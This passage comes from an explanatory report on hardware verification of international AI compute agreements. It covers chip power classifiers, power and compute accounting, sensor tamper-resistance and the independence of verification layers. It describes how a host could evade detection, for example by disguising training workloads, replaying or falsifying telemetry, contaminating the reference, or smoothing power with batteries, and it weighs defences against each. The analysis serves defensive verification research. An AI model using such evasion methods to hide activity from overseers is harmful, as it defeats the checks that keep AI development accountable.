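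With a complete reference, the method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second training windows in every group of disguises. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. That left less than half an hour of declared inference, too little to rule out a false-alarm rate of six an hour. The tests used one small language model and left out the disguise that had worked best against the other two chip-level classifiers.

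An alarm from this method means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. The method also flagged scientific calculations and a training run that discarded every update, and its score couldn't distinguish either from hidden training. The verifier would have to investigate each alarm, as nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly. Investigating every alarm is practical only if the host declares every kind of work it intends to run.

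The method also fails if the reference is wrong. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made the mistake obvious. The failure was more dangerous when he used idle recordings to set the threshold but not to fit the model. Idle time then fit the model poorly, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared inference.

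Training that gets into the reference can have the same effect. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 five-second windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings (340 windows) that set the threshold reduced detection of the hardest hidden run to zero. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it by running known training could conclude that it was working even though it missed the disguised run. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip is doing while the reference is recorded. Calibrating a coolant meter while hidden servers are running causes the same problem.

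### Changing the work or changing the reading

The detection rates for disguised work apply to readings that came from the monitored work. A host that controls the telemetry can leave the training run unchanged and report readings from permitted inference. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the host could invent these readings or replay old ones, and that no improvement to the classifier would solve this. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that prevents the host from altering or replacing the readings.

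| What the host changes | Effect on the reading | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| The workload (disguise) | The reading is genuine but less distinctive | Slower or less efficient training |
| The reported value (falsification) | The reading need not depend on the real work | No loss of training speed |
| The power supply between chips and meter | The reading is genuine but the pattern is weaker | Storage equipment and lost energy |
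| The work recorded as a reference | Later readings are genuine but the comparison is wrong | No lasting change to the training |

Even a classifier that is perfectly accurate on genuine telemetry is no help if the host can easily replace the telemetry. An external probe that the host can't alter prevents this, so the host has to change the physical process to disguise training. How much that change burdens the host therefore matters. A classifier that detects only half of disguised training may still be useful if disguise triples the length of a training run, since the verifier then has more time to notice it.

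Batteries or other storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the regular rise and fall in a training run's power draw. Kimpson and colleagues note that this would not slow the training, but the host would have to buy and maintain the equipment and would lose some energy. Honest operators may also install storage to protect the grid from large swings in demand. The verifier could put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which would charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the training run.

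Comparing telemetry with a trusted meter also limits the false telemetry a host can plausibly report. In the five-meter example, the host attributed the extra power to overhead. It could also claim that the declared work used data that caused a lot of switching. β measures how much covert work the host could hide with such explanations. Rerunning the declared work rules out some of them.

Rahman and Tajdari made a small comparison of this kind. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the readings from a power meter at the wall with the graphics chip's own. The wall meter read 68–80 watts more than the chip for ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180–230 watts more for four kinds of disguise, because the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. The chip's telemetry was genuine throughout but didn't cover that processor. They did not build a detector from the difference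 or test a host that falsified the chip's readings to match the wall meter.

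## What published designs for verifying AI agreements ask of their sensors

The chip experiments assumed that the reading was trustworthy. Published designs for verifying AI agreements have to include a way for the verifier to obtain a trustworthy reading and something to compare it with. These are design studies that nobody has tested against a host trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and Scher and Thiergart describe their own feasibility ratings as rough.

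### What power accounting needs to know

Power accounting, as explained earlier, looks for undeclared chips by comparing a site's expected power draw with its actual draw. The expected figure depends on reference data, as a formula from the research organisation Epoch AI shows. Epoch uses it to estimate the peak demand of large computing clusters:

peak power = rated chip power × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

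The server overhead covers processors, network switches and storage. Epoch estimates it as a factor of 1.82, based on the specifications of an Nvidia server that holds H100 chips. A facility with 10,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each would draw 15.3 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2 and 16.6 megawatts at 1.3. The difference is enough to power more than 800 chips, including their servers and cooling.

The manufacturer supplies the first and third factors, and the host usually supplies the PUE. Epoch could not find the rated power of some Chinese chips or of Google's TPU v5p. A verifier in a US-China agreement would have to measure the power of such chips or accept the other side's figure. Rated power also overstates the power that real workloads draw, as it did in the simulated 10-megawatt facility.

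When a site uses chips of different generations, a single power reading can't determine how much power goes to each generation, or therefore how much computation the site does. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so chips three years apart differ about fourfold in computation per watt. Suppose a host declares that half its power goes to old chips and half to chips three years newer. If all the power went to the newer chips, the meter would read the same, but the site would do 60% more computation than declared. Inspectors who count chips and check their identifiers could notice the difference.

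Scher and Thiergart rate several related methods by feasibility and development time. They rate power and network sensors for chips "high" and estimate that these would take one to two years to develop. They rate telling training from inference by power draw "medium" and estimate less than a year. They guess that a host could defeat simple versions of that method with an overhead of about 20%. Disguises measured since then have mostly had a higher overhead, so this guess may have been too pessimistic about the verifier's chances.

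A state could also try power accounting without the host's permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider grid data obtained by espionage, or devices that measure activity on the grid. They expect such coarse readings to reveal only large violations, and note that a host could mask its power consumption or put the data centre inside a power plant.

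### Three ways to account for computation

Compute accounting also checks whether the declared work explains what the chips did. Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements, because its utilisation can range from below 1% of the peak rate to about 90%. They outline three methods, which all assume the verifier has separately confirmed the declared work by rerunning samples of it.

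| Method | What the verifier measures | How much the declared work explains | Main open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak rate × best realistic utilisation) | Knowing the best realistic utilisation |
| Convert power into operations | Power over time | Declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones | Knowing the energy per operation |
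| Match physical signatures | Active hours and the pattern of power or data traffic | Hours whose pattern matches confirmed work | Whether a host can imitate the pattern in fewer hours |

Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, are active for 100 hours, and the host declares 1.44 × 10²³ operations. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, this work takes all 100,000 chip-hours. At 50% it takes 80,000, which leaves 20,000 unexplained. A host that can reach 50% but persuades the verifier that 40% is the limit can therefore hide a fifth of its chip time. However, a verifier who insists on 50% will suspect an honest host that can only reach 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such hosts become more efficient, and acknowledge that this would transfer technology to them.

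The second method multiplies power by operations per unit of energy and adds up the result over time. That conversion is uncertain, since measurements on the A100 published after the method was proposed show that some operations use 25 times as much energy as others. Training adds a further difficulty because chips often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations involves 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. If the verifier doesn't account for this repetition, a third of an honest host's operations remain unexplained. Banning repetition would close the gap, but Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally has no such gap.

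From a power reading, the verifier may be able to infer only several possibilities, such as one number of operations if the server was training and another if it was running inference. Baker and colleagues show how a host could exploit this. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, while another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The host declares 100 of each, as if the first server ran A and the second ran B. In fact, the first ran B and the second ran A, for a total of 200 of each. The power readings fit both accounts, just as false grid readings can fit a false state. Baker and colleagues would therefore reject any declaration if the host could have done more of both workloads with the same readings.

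For the third method, the verifier needs reference recordings of the declared work. It could make them by running that work on its own similar chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording the work at the host's site instead, while an inspector temporarily reads the code. They acknowledge that the inspector may struggle to confirm that the chips are running the displayed code. The tests on an AI chip showed that a contaminated reference can hide training.

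A host can also overstate the computation it declares. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code with calculations that it never carries out. This resembles a nuclear plant recording stolen material as waste. Baker and colleagues propose checking for duplicate jobs and inspecting the code for useless calculations, and they expect the code inspection to be harder.

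### Where the meters go

Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server, in tamper-evident packaging and in view of cameras. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would then have to subtract the power used by cooling, switches and processors other than the AI chips. Measuring each AI chip separately might require redesigning servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply.

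Putting a sensor on every AI chip in the world's data centres would require making and installing millions of devices. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Using one sensor per rack would require far fewer devices but widen the error margins. Readings also have to be frequent, or come at random times, so that the host can't lower its power use just before each one.

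The host also has reason to distrust the sensors, since they could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to agree on one simple, openly published design. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. The verifier could buy from suppliers it trusts and inspect a random sample of the enclosures for tampering. The open problems they list include designing or finding suitable sensors and making enclosures that can withstand a state's efforts to open them.

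### One reading from the cable to the verifier

Suppose the verifier wants to measure the power one server draws. A probe around the supply cable turns the current into a small voltage, 50 millivolts per ampere for the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used. A converter turns the voltage into numbers, and the device's firmware, its built-in software, scales them with a calibration factor. A network or an inspector then carries the result to the verifier, who compares it with an expected value.

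| Step | Who could make the result wrong | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Current in the cable | The host, by supplying the server another way | Inspections for other cables and generators |
| Probe | Anyone who can reach it unobserved | Seals and cameras |
| Converter and firmware | The designer, the manufacturer or anyone who can load new firmware | A design that both sides have vetted, and samples taken apart |
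| Calibration factor | Whoever set it | A test with a known current, under the verifier's control |
| Network | The host, if it runs the network | Digital signatures, or reading the log on site |
| Expected value | The host or the chip manufacturer | Measurements on the verifier's own chips |

Firmware is hard to check from its own reports, because malicious firmware could report that it is genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore consider physically scanning the memory that holds it. For the network, they would follow the IAEA and have inspectors read the device logs on site while the host's staff watch. The host then can't alter the readings in transit, but the verifier learns of a discrepancy only at the next visit.

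A digital signature protects a reading after the device signs it. The device holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to calculate a code from each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to that reading. If the server draws 10 kilowatts and the host changes the signed reading to 9 on the network, the check fails.

But suppose someone has set the calibration factor 10% too low. When the server draws 10 kilowatts, the firmware calculates 9, and the device puts a valid signature on the wrong figure. The signature would also be valid if the probe were around the wrong cable, or if the host had moved part of the server's supply to a cable without a meter. An old reading's signature also stays valid, so each reading needs a time or serial number to prevent the host from replaying it.

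A signature identifies the device only while the private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted the key from a chip that reports its own location could make a different chip answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but they consider it unclear how well the chip protects the key against a state.

### Securing the chip or measuring from outside

One response to these problems is to secure the chip's own reports. The chip would start only with approved firmware (secure boot) and sign a statement of what it is running (attestation). If the hardware is sound, the host's software can't replace the readings after the circuit takes them and before the chip signs them. Gargiulo and Kulp call for research on such attested channels, though their experiment used an external probe.

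On-chip reporting can record the code and data that the chip actually used, which no power meter can do. Baker and colleagues expect it to leave the smallest margins of error eventually. It could also reduce the need for inspectors on site. Scher and Thiergart note that the verifier might not even need to know a chip's location, since a chip with strong enough protection could report from anywhere.

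Its main weakness is hardware security. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production, and the verifier may not trust the manufacturer. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion at the price Baker and colleagues use, $30,000 each.

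The chip's records also put confidentiality at risk, because they include the host's most valuable secrets. Proposals rely on Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets an approved program analyse encrypted data and release only the result. That feature depends on the same hardware security, so a flaw in it could both expose the host's models and allow false reports.

Supporters of external sensors want to separate the measuring device from the chip it monitors. The device's makers can then put security ahead of speed, the verifier can attach it to chips already in use, and the host can't simply report a different number. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that an external probe requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, and the verifier would need a second kind of meter to measure total energy.

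Measuring from outside doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. A slower probe should reveal less, with little loss of accuracy. Baker and colleagues would also keep sensors off the internet and limit how much data can leave the site.

A verifier could also use both methods. A host that broke the chip's security would then still have to report work consistent with the actual power draw.

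A third design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip and encloses both in a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years of development for a basic version that reports location, and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. They estimate two to five years for versions that monitor what the chip computes. This design avoids replacing the AI chips, but both sides still have to trust the processor, the case and whoever made them.

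### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues organise their methods into six layers that they call "largely independent": security features on the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any layer should be able to verify compliance without the others. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue for combining methods, comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese in which one slice covers the holes in another.

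That reasoning depends on the layers having different weaknesses. Suppose two layers each miss a violation 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each layer's misses come from a flaw in equipment they share, that flaw disables both layers 10% of the time, and both miss the violation about 11% of the time. Adding a third layer that uses the same equipment can't bring the figure below 10%.

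Both technical layers that use external devices need a trusted cluster, a set of computers on which the verifier can rerun declared work while the host controls what information leaves. The power sensors can't confirm the declared work, so the sensor layer fails if the cluster does. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme with a similar dependence, in which special hardware in data centres works alongside one mutually verified data centre.

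The chip supplier is another shared point of failure. The verifier may want the cluster to contain the same kind of chip as the host's, so that reruns and power signatures match. If the manufacturer has hidden a function in that chip, it could corrupt both the on-chip reports and the reference for the external sensors. To address this risk, Baker and colleagues propose converting some of the code to run on different hardware and modelling how the chip should behave. They also say that many of the technical methods need the same kinds of secure software and hardware.

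Seals, cameras and inspections protect equipment in all three technical layers, so a host that can deceive the inspectors may defeat more than one layer. Most of the layers also test the host's declarations, but if the list of data centres omits a site, no meter or tap would be installed there.

The three personnel layers (whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering) depend heavily on the same people. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any large violation might require dozens of people to stay silent. But a host that confines the work to a small, loyal group weakens whistleblowing and interviews and makes it harder for an intelligence agency to recruit a source, though agencies can still intercept communications or break into computers. Baker and colleagues add that automating AI research could shrink the number of people involved.

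The claim of independence is therefore more convincing between the technical and personnel groups than within either. A flaw in a chip doesn't make employees less likely to report a violation, and the engineers who exploit the flaw become potential witnesses.

### What exists so far

This literature describes no agreement or pilot programme that uses such sensors. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that pilot programmes were still needed and that most of the technical problems they identified had received little or no work. The closest trial they mention involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. The trial used Confidential Computing to run private safety tests of AI models and did not measure power or account for computation.

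In 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp still described a regulator's use of their probe as a future possibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did their work, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example for governments to consider. Its terms would limit the scale of AI training, but no state is bound by them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report likewise discusses verification as something world leaders would need if they agreed to limit AI development.

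*Verification for International AI Governance* says it may be possible to verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments make serious efforts. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if governments needed an agreement sooner, giving inspectors more access could often replace the missing technology. For example, inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which requires little new equipment but exposes the secrets that the sensors are meant to protect.
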